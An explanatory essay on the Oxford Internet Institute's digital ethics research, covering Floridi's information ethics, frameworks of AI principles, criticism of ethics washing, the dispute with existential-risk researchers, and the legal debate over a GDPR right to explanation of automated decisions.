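# The Oxford Internet Institute's digital ethics and its criticism of AI extinction warnings

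## Who are the Oxford Internet Institute's digital ethicists?

The Oxford Internet Institute (OII) is a department of the University of Oxford that studies how the internet and related technologies affect society. Since the 2010s, a group of philosophers and lawyers there has produced a large body of work in digital ethics, the study of moral problems raised by data, algorithms, and the practices and infrastructure around them. Much of it addresses practical questions, such as how someone can find out why a computer turned down their loan application, or who should check a hiring program for bias before an employer relies on it. Several members of the group have also argued publicly that warnings of human extinction from AI are implausible and draw attention away from harms AI already causes. This put them on one side of a long dispute in AI policy, and some of the best-known people on the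 other side also worked for Oxford until 2024.

### A social science department

The University of Oxford's *Our departments* page places the OII in the Social Sciences Division, alongside economics, law, education and politics. Philosophy and computer science are based elsewhere in the university, though the OII employs people from both fields. The economist Andrew Graham did more than anyone to set up the institute. In his memoir-like history, *The Origins of the Oxford Internet Institute*, he counts nine disciplines to which its researchers contributed in recent national research assessments, including sociology, psychology, geography and law.

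In June 2000 Oxford's vice-chancellor, Colin Lucas, invited the Labour member of parliament Derek Wyatt to tell some senior academics what the university might do about the internet. One of them was Graham, then acting head of Balliol College, who had been looking since 1998 for an internet-related use for an empty college building. The philanthropist Stephanie Shirley, who had made her money in technology, agreed to back the proposed department if the government also contributed. Oxford announced the department on 4 May 2001. Shirley's foundation gave £10 million, split between the university and Balliol, and the public funding council for English universities added £5 million, according to the announcement that the Democracies Online Newswire circulated.

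Graham argued for the department partly because the internet lacked the usual ways of checking whether a claim was sound, and he thought universities could act as trusted providers of information. AI was not the reason for founding it. The department's work is still broad. The Oxford Internet Institute's *About* page describes its subject as "the social science of the Internet" and cites early research on "fake news", studies of technology and wellbeing that use industry data, and a system for rating how gig economy companies treat their workers. About 80 master's students and seven doctoral students graduate each year.

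Ethics is one of several strands of the OII's work, and no digital ethicist has ever been its director, though two of the people introduced below, Luciano Floridi and Brent Mittelstadt, have held the more junior post of director of research. The current director, Scott Hale, who took over in January 2026, uses computational methods to study misinformation and communication across languages (Oxford Internet Institute, 2025). William Dutton, the first full-time director, spoke at the institute's twenty-fifth anniversary. In *Personal Reflections on Twenty-Five Years of the Oxford Internet Institute*, Dutton (2026) named independent research and an interdisciplinary character "anchored in the social sciences" as lasting priorities. He also wondered whether the department could keep that independence now that AI and social media are so contentious.

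### The Digital Ethics Lab

Luciano Floridi, an Italian philosopher, became professor of philosophy and ethics of information at the Oxford Internet Institute (OII) in 2013. He had trained in philosophical logic, and during the 1990s the subject of his books shifted from ancient scepticism to computing and the internet. In May 2017 the OII launched the Digital Ethics Lab under his leadership (Oxford Internet Institute, 2017). The lab aimed to identify and enhance the benefits of digital technology and to avoid or reduce its risks. Its launch announcement listed more than twenty topics, including algorithms, health, surveillance, cyberconflict and robotics, but not extinction or superintelligence (a machine that far surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual tasks). Floridi did warn at the launch that the results of bad decisions about technology "may be hard to reverse". He disagrees with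 people who fear an AI catastrophe, but he has never disputed that technology can do lasting damage.

Mariarosaria Taddeo served as the lab's deputy director, according to Cyber Security Oxford's university profile, *Mariarosaria Taddeo*. She is also a philosopher, and wrote her doctorate at Padua on trust in distributed artificial systems. She joined the OII in 2016 and specialised in the ethics of cyber conflict and defence. Since 2021, she has been a member of a panel that advises the UK Ministry of Defence on ethics, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Mariarosaria Taddeo* page. She now leads a research group on digital ethics and defence technologies.

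Many doctoral students and junior researchers worked with these two. Carl Öhman and David Watson, who were among them, edited *The 2018 Yearbook of the Digital Ethics Lab*, which gives a fair picture of the lab. Öhman and Watson (2019) call its approach "translational", a term borrowed from medicine, where translational research turns findings in biology into treatments. The lab wanted to turn moral philosophy into guidelines that officials or companies could apply, going "from the whiteboard of academia to the desk of policy making". It would start from a principle such as autonomy or dignity and work out what that principle requires when it collides with other values.

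The chapters are more varied than that slogan suggests. Thomas King reviews the crimes that AI might plausibly make possible. Taddeo argues that strategists are wrong to model deterrence in cyberspace on deterrence with conventional weapons. Josh Cowls sorts threats to privacy by whether they arise in collecting, analysing or using data. Öhman asks what should happen to the data people leave online when they die, and Floridi closes the book with a proposal for a new kind of politics. These writers speculated about the future and about human nature, but mostly by extending what existing technology was already doing.

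The lab also deliberately kept close ties to powerful institutions. In 2021 Oxford submitted Floridi's work to the national research assessment as an example of scholarship with effects outside the university. The submission, *Defining A New Ethics for the Digital Age*, credits him with influencing the European Commission, the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the Vatican and Microsoft. Universities write these documents to win credit and funding, so the praise deserves some skepticism, but the advisory posts are a matter of record. Some of his research funding came from the industry he studied. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Luciano Floridi* page lists who funded his research over five years, by his own disclosure, including public bodies such as the European Commission and the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, as well as Facebook,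 Fujitsu, Google, Microsoft and Tencent. This doesn't show that the companies shaped his conclusions, but it makes it hard to describe the OII's ethicists as outsiders to the technology business.

Floridi stepped down as the lab's director in June 2021 and left for Yale in July 2023.

### The Governance of Emerging Technologies programme

Floridi's lab was a philosopher's project that extended into policy. The Governance of Emerging Technologies (GET) programme gave law an equal place from the start. The Oxford Internet Institute introduced its three coordinators in a press release, *New research to explore governance of emerging technologies* (16 December 2019): Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar; Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist; and Chris Russell, a specialist in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from data.

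The three disciplines correspond to three questions set out on the Oxford Internet Institute's *Programme on the Governance of Emerging Technologies* page: what the law requires, what is ethically desirable, and what is technically feasible. If a bank scores loan applicants by machine, for example, a lawyer can say what data protection and discrimination law oblige the bank to do, and an ethicist can ask whether applicants deserve more than that. Someone then has to find out whether any method can deliver it, because a right to an explanation is of little use if nobody can extract one from the software. Legal and ethical work that leaves out the technical question tends to end in demands that engineers ignore, while engineers who start with the technical question can build tools for a problem that no court or applicant has.

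GET organised its research under three themes. "Accountability and explainability" concerns how people can understand automated systems and hold those who design and use them to account. "Data and inferences" concerns what companies deduce about people, which can reveal more than anything those people chose to disclose. For example, a shop might infer from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant. "Bias and fairness" covers how to detect, measure and reduce discrimination by algorithms. The programme's first work came from four existing OII projects. One was on explaining "black-box" decisions, which are made by systems whose inner workings are hidden or too complex to follow. Two were on a proposed right to reasonable inferences, and the fourth was on ethical auditing.

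GET's funders in 2019 were the Miami Foundation, the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science), the British Academy, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Luminate, a philanthropic organisation. A later account, the University of Oxford's *Towards better governance of emerging technologies*, adds the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Wellcome Trust and the UK's Department of Health and Social Care. Neither list includes a technology company, whereas Floridi's own funders have included some. Companies including Google, IBM and Amazon have since used GET's methods, however.

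GET was due to end in 2022, according to the press release, but it ran until December 2024. Of its coordinators, Mittelstadt is now professor of data ethics and policy at the OII, and Russell became an associate professor there in AI, government and policy in 2023. Wachter holds a professorship at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany alongside her Oxford chair, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Prof. Sandra Wachter* profile.

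### In what sense a tradition?

These researchers form a "tradition" in the sense that they shared methods and colleagues, though they never signed a manifesto. The two groups belonged to the same department, and their members wrote together. In 2017, before GET existed, Wachter joined Floridi, Taddeo and Corinne Cath in comparing American, European and British plans for AI. Both groups usually began with a technology that people already used or could plausibly build soon, tested it against a moral principle or a legal right, and ended with a proposal that a regulator or a company could adopt.

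Floridi has written several volumes setting out a philosophical system about the nature of information, and some of his views on AI follow from it. But Wachter's analysis of European discrimination law does not depend on that system.

### Existential risk, longtermism and the Future of Humanity Institute

The dispute over extinction turns on three terms that newspaper articles often run together.

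An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales takes his wording from a colleague, Toby Ord. The second half of the definition covers outcomes in which people survive, and *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) repeats two of Ord's examples: an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a dictatorship that never ends. Even a war that killed hundreds of millions of people would not be an existential catastrophe in this sense if humanity eventually recovered.

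Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism is the view that it is the most important one. The usual argument is that if humanity lasts for many thousands more years, most of the people who will ever live have not been born yet, and that if their lives count as much as ours, even a small reduction in the chance of extinction is worth a great deal.

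Existential-risk framing presents AI policy mainly as a way to prevent extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A government uses this framing when it puts loss of control over AI at the centre of its plans, rather than listing it among a dozen concerns.

Someone can fear extinction from AI without any interest in longtermism, since extinction would kill everybody alive today, which is bad enough on any moral view. Someone else can think the risk is real and still consider the framing a political mistake. So neither an objection to longtermism nor evidence that the framing does harm shows by itself that the risk is small or imaginary. Bales describes a route to existential catastrophe through familiar harms, including disinformation, cyberattacks and rising inequality, that make each other worse. He claims only that this is plausible enough to deserve study, but if he is right, some of the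 problems that digital ethicists work on are also existential risks in an early form.

Much of this vocabulary spread from another Oxford research centre, the Future of Humanity Institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, within the university's Faculty of Philosophy, to study what it called big-picture questions for human civilisation. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) and Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) brought existential risk to a wide public. In its closing statement, the institute said it had contributed to the origins of longtermism, effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources) and the field of AI alignment. It also published work on the malicious use of AI, on truthful AI systems and on making AI researchers consider the wider effects of their work, all of which could plausibly have come from the OII. Relations with its host faculty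 went badly. The faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

The two sides worked in the same small city for most of a decade, and the Institute's side included philosophers as well as social scientists. Floridi held a fellowship at a centre for practical ethics in the same Faculty of Philosophy, and Oxford entered his research in the national assessment under philosophy.

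The OII has no official position on extinction risk, and its members differ. When the UK government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the University of Oxford (2023) published reactions from its experts under their own names, including one from Ana Valdivia, a lecturer at the OII. Floridi, Wachter and others also speak only for themselves in their better-known public statements. Some of the department's research overlaps with safety researchers' concerns. The OII's *Research Programme on AI, Government and Policy* supports a doctoral project on how people's control is undermined when they deal with AI systems, and on ways to give people more power as those systems grow more advanced.

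## What do they mean by data ethics and digital ethics?

Data ethics and digital ethics are nearly the same subject. *What is Data Ethics* (Floridi and Taddeo, 2016) defined data ethics in terms of data, algorithms and practices. The University of Oxford later described Floridi's "digital ethics" to the national research assessors in almost exactly the same words. The subject grew out of a philosophical system in which even a stone has some moral worth, and it later became part of guidelines for the European Commission.

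### The infosphere

Floridi uses "infosphere" to mean the whole environment of information and everything in it. That includes databases and websites, as well as people, because they too take in, store and pass on information. In *The Fourth Revolution* (2014) he argued that digital technology has eroded the distinction between being online and being offline. For example, someone walking to work is still in the infosphere if her phone is sending out her location.

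Floridi used environmental ethics as a model for a more radical claim. Moral philosophers long asked mainly how actions affect people. Many then argued that animals count too, because they can suffer, and some environmental philosophers extended moral concern to all living things. Floridi's *The Ethics of Information* (2013) extends it to everything that exists. Anything can be described as a structure of information, and Floridi holds that every such structure has some worth simply because it exists. He replaces suffering with "entropy", by which he means the destruction or corruption of informational things, not the physicist's measure of disorder. His most basic moral law is that nobody ought to cause entropy in the infosphere. On this view, a person who burns the last copy of a dull manuscript does something slightly wrong, even if nobody would ever have read it.

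The philosopher Philip Brey objected in 2008 that Floridi had not shown why being an informational object should give a thing any worth of its own. Brey thought that lifeless things deserve respect only because of what they mean or could mean to people. Floridi's view also implies that spam emails and landmines have some worth, since they are informational objects too. Floridi answers that this worth is minimal and that other considerations can override it. By default, anyone who wants to destroy something owes a reason, which is easy to give for a landmine. This answer removes most of the absurdity, but it doesn't supply the argument Brey asked for, and a worth that almost any human interest can override will rarely change what anyone should do.

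Little of the group's later work depends on how this argument is settled. Floridi and Taddeo wanted data ethics to produce solutions that benefit societies, individuals and the environment, and a reader who thinks only people matter in themselves can accept nearly everything they later proposed.

### Data, algorithms and practices

Floridi and Taddeo moved from information to data by changing the "level of abstraction", their term for the choice of which features of a thing to examine for a given purpose. An engineer studying a car's aerodynamics looks at its shape and weight, while a buyer may care only about its colour. In their history of the field, ethicists of computing began in the 1960s with the professional duties of people who designed and used computers. They turned to the computer itself in the mid-1980s, to information after 2000, and then to data, because some data trigger an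 action without ever becoming information for anybody. Floridi and Taddeo concede that this last shift is "probably more semantic than conceptual". Its practical purpose was to steer people away from labels such as "robo-ethics", which emphasise hardware when the problems come from what the hardware does with software and data.

They divided the subject into three parts. The ethics of data deals with collecting and analysing large datasets. One problem is re-identification, where someone links several datasets and works out who an "anonymous" person is. Another is group privacy, because an organisation can treat a whole group worse without identifying anyone in it. For example, an insurer might learn that people in certain streets who shop late at night make more claims, and raise all their premiums.

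The ethics of algorithms concerns who is responsible when a program, especially one that learns from data, does something its designers didn't foresee or want. Floridi and Taddeo include missed opportunities as well as harms. The ethics of practices covers the people and organisations in charge and the professional codes that might guide them. Its main topics are consent, users' privacy and secondary use, which means using data for a purpose other than the one they were collected for.

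Most real problems involve more than one part, so the authors describe the parts as three axes and each problem as a point in the space between them. If a hospital gives a company its patients' scans to train a diagnostic program, someone might be able to re-identify patients from the scans, the program may fail on patients unlike those in the scans, and the hospital has to decide whether the patients' original consent covers any of this. An ethics committee that looked only at consent would miss the other two problems.

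Floridi and Taddeo also wanted to avoid both public rejection and overly rigid law. Their example of public rejection was care.data, an English health service scheme to pool patients' records from family doctors, which collapsed after people objected to how the service had handled it. They thought some amendments that members of the European Parliament had proposed to the EU's data protection regulation would have blocked useful research. Ethics in this tradition is partly a way of making innovation acceptable, and some later critics distrusted it for that reason.

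The definition does not limit the subject to harms that have already happened. In slides published by the University of Oxford (2018), Taddeo used the same three axes and called for foresight about "current and future ethical problems". An AI system that threatened human survival would be a moral problem about algorithms. When members of the group set extinction aside, they did so because they found it implausible or distracting, not because their definition of the field required it.

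### Six concerns about algorithms

The most useful tool from this early period is probably a map of what can go wrong with a decision-making algorithm. Mittelstadt, Allo, Taddeo, Wachter and Floridi drew it up in *The ethics of algorithms* (2016) after reviewing the academic debate. It sets out six concerns along the path from data to action. An algorithm turns data into evidence for a conclusion, and a person or another program then acts on that conclusion. Three concerns are about the evidence, two are about the action and its effects, and the last is about who is responsible for the whole process.

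An imaginary retailer trains a program on the CVs of 5,000 past employees and the ratings their managers gave them. The program scores new applicants, and recruiters interview only the top fifth.

The first concern is inconclusive evidence. The program finds patterns that may not be causal and that hold only on average. Suppose that 60% of past employees who had frequently changed jobs left within a year. The program marks down every applicant with that history, including the 40% who would have stayed. The pattern is real, but it's a weak reason to reject any particular person.

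Another fault is inscrutable evidence. The score may combine hundreds of features in a way that neither the applicant nor the recruiter can follow, so nobody can check whether a rejection had a sensible reason. Evidence can also be misguided, because a conclusion is only as reliable as the data behind it. If managers gave women lower ratings for the same work, the program will learn their prejudice as though it were a fact about performance.

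Even if the retailer fixes all of this, so that the ratings are sound, the patterns are strong and anyone can read the reasons, the program may still reject disabled applicants far more often than others, perhaps because it favors people without gaps in employment. One can object to this unfair outcome without finding any mistake in the evidence, though people disagree about how to measure unfairness.

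Transformative effects appear more slowly and are harder to trace to a single decision. Applicants learn to write CVs for the program. Recruiters start to think of a good worker as someone with a high score. The program may also infer an illness from a gap in an applicant's employment, which takes away her choice about whether to mention it. These effects raise concerns about autonomy and privacy even if every individual decision is defensible.

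The last concern is traceability. When the retailer discovers that it has been rejecting good applicants for two years, it has to find the cause, and then someone has to take responsibility. The software company can blame the retailer's data, and the retailer can blame the software. The managers who wrote the ratings didn't know anyone would train a program on them.

The map is useful because people tend to use the word "bias" for several of these faults, even though the faults need different remedies. Cleaner data would help with the managers' prejudice but wouldn't make the score readable. But the map doesn't rank the concerns or settle conflicts between them, and it is better suited to a program that scores people than to a chatbot that talks to someone for months. Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues, again including Taddeo and Floridi, later revised the 2016 review because research had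 grown so much and new problems had appeared.

### From 47 principles to five

By 2018, companies, governments and charities were publishing many lists of AI principles. Atomium, a European think tank, set up a project called AI4People, and Floridi chaired its scientific committee of twelve experts. In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) compared six existing lists instead of writing another. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) explains the comparison in more detail. The documents had to be less than three years old, address AI and society as a whole, and come from reputable bodies of at least national scope.

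The six came from a conference at Asilomar in California, the University of Montreal, the engineers' association IEEE, an ethics group advising the European Commission, a House of Lords committee, and the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, academics and campaigners. Together they yielded 47 principles, after the authors had set aside some that concerned only research policy or an organisation's internal aims. They then sorted the 47 under the four principles of bioethics, plus one of their own:

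- Beneficence, or doing good. The documents variously speak of well-being, the common good, human dignity and a sustainable planet.
- Non-maleficence, or avoiding harm. Privacy appears here in five of the six documents, alongside warnings about misuse.
- Autonomy, which the authors read as people keeping the power to decide which decisions to hand over. A pilot can use the autopilot but must be able to switch it off.
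- Justice, which covers shared benefits and an end to unfair discrimination. One document adds the protection of social insurance and healthcare.
- Explicability, the new one, which combines two questions: how does the system work, and who is responsible for the way it works?

They added explicability because the other four depend on it. Without some idea of how a system behaves, nobody can tell whether it is doing harm or decide sensibly whether to delegate a choice to it. They also thought AI differs from medicine here. A patient knows who the doctor is, but a small number of people design AI systems that affect almost everybody, and the same person may be in either group at different times.

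The overlap between the six documents is less impressive than Floridi and Cowls suggested when they called it "impressive and reassuring". "Do good" and "avoid harm" are so broad that almost any principle for AI would fit under at least one of them. Floridi and Cowls point out that the documents often use similar terms to mean different things, and in their table the IEEE's list matches only three of the five principles. They also acknowledge that all six documents came from global initiatives or Western liberal democracies, so the agreement is little evidence about views in China or India.

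The Asilomar list warned of an AI arms race and of "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system keeps improving its own design. Floridi and Cowls placed both warnings under non-maleficence and did not mock them. Earlier in their paper, they wrote that it "smacks of superstition" to think a machine is intelligent because it behaves as if it were. That remark is closer in tone to Floridi's public arguments about superintelligence, and it rests on his account of artificial agents.

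AI4People made 20 recommendations, including an EU oversight agency modelled on the European Medicines Agency, an ombudsperson for complaints about AI, and compulsory liability insurance for certain products. It also considered using too little AI a danger in itself, and named heavy-handed regulation and public fear as possible causes.

### Mittelstadt's criticism

Mittelstadt, who had led the work on the six concerns, doubted that agreed principles would achieve much. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), he noted that at least 84 initiatives had by then published statements of principles. He accepted that many of them had converged on something like the principles of medical ethics, but he argued that those principles work in medicine because of the conditions around them, most of which AI development lacks.

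He first compares the aims of medicine and AI. Doctors and patients both want the patient to get well, and doctors have a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. AI has no equivalent of the patient. The firm that sells our retailer its hiring program has the retailer as its customer and owes its main duty to shareholders. Rejected applicants are not clients of either company.

Medical ethics also has a long history of reform after abuses by doctors. The Nuremberg Code followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the United States wrote new research rules after the Tuskegee study, in which doctors withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. Software developers come from many backgrounds and may never meet the people they harm. Mittelstadt finds their professional codes shorter and more abstract than medicine's.

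Mittelstadt's third contrast, over methods, seems to me the most damaging to the five principles. Hospitals have ethics committees, precedents and accumulated policies that turn "respect autonomy" into something a nurse can do. AI developers have no tested way of putting principles into practice, and each step involves a new moral choice. For example, two companies can both promise that their hiring programs are fair, but one selects men and women at equal rates while the other applies the same cut-off score to everybody. These policies can conflict, and the companies' shared commitment to fairness doesn't justify either of them. He argues that agreement on a principle doesn't extend to the rules people derive from it.

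Finally, a doctor can lose the licence to practise for serious misconduct, but a software engineer expelled from a professional association can usually keep working. Mittelstadt cites a study which found that the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, had little effect on the decisions of students and working engineers. A meta-analysis of codes of ethics found that having one made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour unless the organisation built it into its culture and enforced it.

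Medicine faces commercial pressures too, because hospitals have budgets and private companies develop many of the drugs. Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation stops these pressures from overriding patients' welfare. I think he is right, but if medicine relies so heavily on regulation, the lesson for AI is to regulate it, and principles might still help legislators decide what to require. Mittelstadt more or less accepts this, since he would count principles as a success if they led to a legal framework with clear duties towards users.

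Based on this diagnosis, he proposed binding accountability structures, research inside companies on real products, and licences for developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with police facial recognition. He also thought that AI ethics paid too much attention to individual developers' conduct and too little to their employers' business models, and that it should stop treating moral disagreements as design flaws that engineers could fix.

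### Ethics washing and the Google councils

Floridi worried about empty principles too. Floridi (2019), in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, described five ways in which organisations abuse ethics:

- Ethics shopping: picking whichever principles justify what the organisation already does.
- Ethics bluewashing: making misleading claims or superficial gestures in order to look more ethical, as "greenwashing" companies do with the environment.
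- Ethics lobbying: offering self-regulation to delay or weaken laws that are needed.
- Ethics dumping: doing research abroad that would be unacceptable at home, then importing the results. A European company might train facial recognition on data from a country with weak privacy law.
- Ethics shirking: doing less of one's duty in places where it seems to bring less return, often where institutions are weak.

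Bluewashing is Floridi's name for what most people call ethics washing. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger used the more common term that spring. According to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), he accused technology companies of paying for academic ethics to create an illusion of action while real regulation stalled. Metzinger and Floridi both sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, but they disagreed about its ethics guidelines. Floridi recommended them as a remedy for ethics shopping because companies could now subscribe to one public standard. Metzinger, writing in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, described them as a case of ethics washing.

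Floridi was an awkward person to give this warning, because he had twice joined councils that Google set up to advise it. The first dealt with the "right to be forgotten", after the EU's highest court ruled in 2014 that people could ask search engines to remove some results about them. The second, in 2019, was to advise on AI. Google closed it within about ten days of announcing it, after employees protested against another member, the head of a conservative think tank. Floridi's paper appeared the following month. In it, he lists advisory groups that "may be powerless or insufficiently critical" among the tools of bluewashing, and discloses in a footnote that he had been a member of Google's.

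Journalists made a wider charge about technology companies' funding of Floridi's research. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reported that he had retweeted a profile calling him the "Google philosopher". The New Statesman (2019) found that Google and its AI company DeepMind had supported OII research on the ethics of AI, the civic duties of technology firms, and the auditing of automated decisions. In their paper on the five principles, Floridi and Cowls acknowledge that Facebook and Google supported Floridi's work. People from IBM, the internet company Naver and the trade association Digital Europe also co-wrote AI4People.

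The 2015 report of Google's first council is a fair test of how much these ties should count against the work. On the most disputed question, most of the council's members sided with Google and said that it need only remove results from the European versions of its search engine. The EU's highest court also declined, in 2019, to require removal worldwide, which makes the members' position look less like favoritism. A company would also have little reason to pay for a proposal for a new regulator with compulsory insurance. It is harder to rule out that funding can affect which questions researchers ask. Mittelstadt's complaint that AI ethics left business models alone fits a field that depended on those businesses for money and access. He declares a smaller tie of his own, travel costs that DeepMind had reimbursed.

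### What the law took from the principles

Floridi has always said that self-regulation cannot replace law. He sees it as useful where no law exists yet, where a law needs interpreting, or where the right thing to do goes beyond what the law requires. He calls the last of these "soft ethics". Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a discussion of his later book contrasts soft ethics with "hard ethics", which it describes as the laws people must obey.

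Floridi's principles influenced law most clearly through the Commission's expert group. Its 2019 guidelines adopted respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Floridi and Cowls say the group adopted all five of their principles, although beneficence isn't listed separately. They add that the guidelines influenced the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. By 2019, 42 countries had endorsed the OECD principles. The expert group's adoption of Floridi's principles is evidence of their influence, but it doesn't independently confirm that they were the right ones, because Floridi was a member of the group.

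The guidelines turned their principles into seven requirements, including human oversight, transparency, and privacy and data governance. The preamble to the EU's AI Act of 2024 recalls all seven and describes them as non-binding, but several reappear in the articles as legal duties for high-risk systems. Of the principles, beneficence gained the least legal force. The Act doesn't require anyone to build AI that does good, and it leaves aims such as environmental sustainability largely to voluntary codes of conduct.

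The Act lists hiring programs as high-risk. The company that sold one to our retailer would have to examine the program's training data for bias, give the retailer enough information to interpret the scores, design the program so that a person can overrule it, and make it keep records automatically so that people can trace what went wrong. These duties address four or five of the concerns on the 2016 map fairly directly, though the Act also draws on older European law about product safety and fundamental rights. The Act does not require developers to hold a licence.

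## How can a person challenge an automated decision?

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), lets people contest some decisions that computers make about them. Contesting a decision is hard without knowing the reasons for it, and lawyers argued for about eight years over whether the GDPR also entitles people to those reasons. Three OII researchers doubted that it did. Two of them then helped design a method that companies could use to explain decisions, whatever the law turned out to require.

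### Does the GDPR contain a right to an explanation?

The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, and it took effect in May 2018. In between, officials, journalists and academics often wrote that the law would require companies to explain any decision an algorithm made. Bryce Goodman, then at the OII, and the statistician Seth Flaxman made an influential version of this claim. In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that the claim was wrong.

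They began with what "explanation" might mean. It could be an account of how a system works in general, or of why it reached one particular decision. It could also come before the decision (*ex ante*) or after it (*ex post*). For a lender that scores applicants by computer, the combinations look like this:

| | How the system works | Why it made this decision |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | The lender tells applicants that it scores income and missed payments | Usually impossible, since there is no decision yet |
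| After the decision | The lender gives the same general account | The lender tells the applicant her score and how much each fact about her counted |

Goodman and Flaxman's claim needed the bottom right-hand box. Wachter and her co-authors looked for it in three parts of the GDPR.

Article 22 covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone credit online. A company may make such a decision if a contract requires it, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision, but the article doesn't mention giving her an explanation.

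Recital 71 repeats almost the same safeguards as the article and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". But recitals are part of an EU law's preamble. Courts use them to interpret the articles, and the EU's highest court held in 1989 that a recital cannot itself create a rule. The drafters probably left the right out of the article deliberately. In 2013 a European Parliament report put it in the article, but the Council, where national governments negotiate, suggested moving it to a recital, and the final text did so.

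That left Articles 13 to 15, which entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Under Articles 13 and 14, a company gives this information around the time it obtains the data, before making any decision, so the company can only describe the system in general. Article 15 was harder to dismiss, because a person can use it to ask for information after a decision. Based on how courts had applied a similar right of access under the EU's 1995 data protection directive, Wachter and colleagues concluded that Article 15 also covered only the general workings of the system. They called this more limited right a "right to be informed".

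Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi saw the GDPR's lack of a right to an explanation of automated decisions as a weakness. They warned that the law might turn out "toothless" and proposed changes to strengthen it. They also conceded that a court might one day read such a right into the safeguards of Article 22.

Two other legal scholars, Selbst and Powles, replied within the year in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*. They thought too much of the debate was about a label, and that Articles 13 to 15 grant "a right to explanation, whether one uses the phrase or not". Information is meaningful only if the person can use it, and at a minimum it must let her exercise her other rights, including the right to contest the decision.

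They also doubted that anyone could neatly separate how a system works from why it made a decision. If a lender gives an applicant its complete scoring rule, she can enter her own figures and see why she was rejected. Wachter and her co-authors had accepted this for simple models that a company fully discloses. The argument is less convincing for a model with millions of learned parameters, because no applicant could do the calculation. The disagreement mattered in practice for those models, because a lender could satisfy a right to be informed with one standard paragraph on its website, and a rejected applicant would learn nothing about her own case.

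### The Court's answer

The Court of Justice of the European Union answered this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator in Austria had refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked how the firm had reached that rating, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good. The firm refused to say more, claiming that its method was a trade secret.

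An Austrian federal court ruled in October 2019 that the firm had broken the GDPR. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had told CK enough, although the firm had told her nothing new since. She sued again, and the Viennese court asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information" required.

The Court held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the system works and of the result in their own case. It relied mainly on the purpose of the right, which is to let people give their view of a decision and contest it. They can't do either properly if they don't understand the reasons for the decision. The Court used Recital 71 to support this reading.

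A company therefore has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used. It can't use the system's complexity as an excuse. It also can't just send her a mathematical formula or a description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile like CK's, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result.

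A company also can no longer withhold information just by claiming it is a trade secret. It has to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that normally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

On the main question, Selbst and Powles were right and the OII authors were wrong. The Court asked what the right was for, as Selbst and Powles had done, and did not discuss the drafting history. The OII authors had a stronger case that the right would cover few decisions, since it applies only to automated decisions of the kind described in Article 22. But the Court has interpreted that category broadly too. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a law firm's briefing, describes a 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA, under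 which a credit score counts as an automated decision if a lender or other company "draws strongly" on it. If a bank employee really weighs the score against other evidence, though, the applicant may have no right to an explanation under the GDPR.

CK's case also supports a different concern. In *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2018) argued that individual rights in privacy law had long placed an unreasonable burden on ordinary people. They feared that a right to an explanation would create an illusion of a remedy, and wanted more attention to measures that improve decisions without anyone having to complain, such as impact assessments. CK won in 2019 but was still in litigation in 2025 over a contract worth €10 a month, which few people would do. Her persistence has helped everyone else in the EU, because companies there now have to follow the ruling, but somebody still has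 to ask for each explanation and judge whether it is any good.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a separate right to an explanation. The European Commission publishes the text on its *Article 86* page. The right covers most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and access to essential services. A person can ask for an explanation if an organisation bases a decision on the output of an AI system used for one of these purposes, and the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

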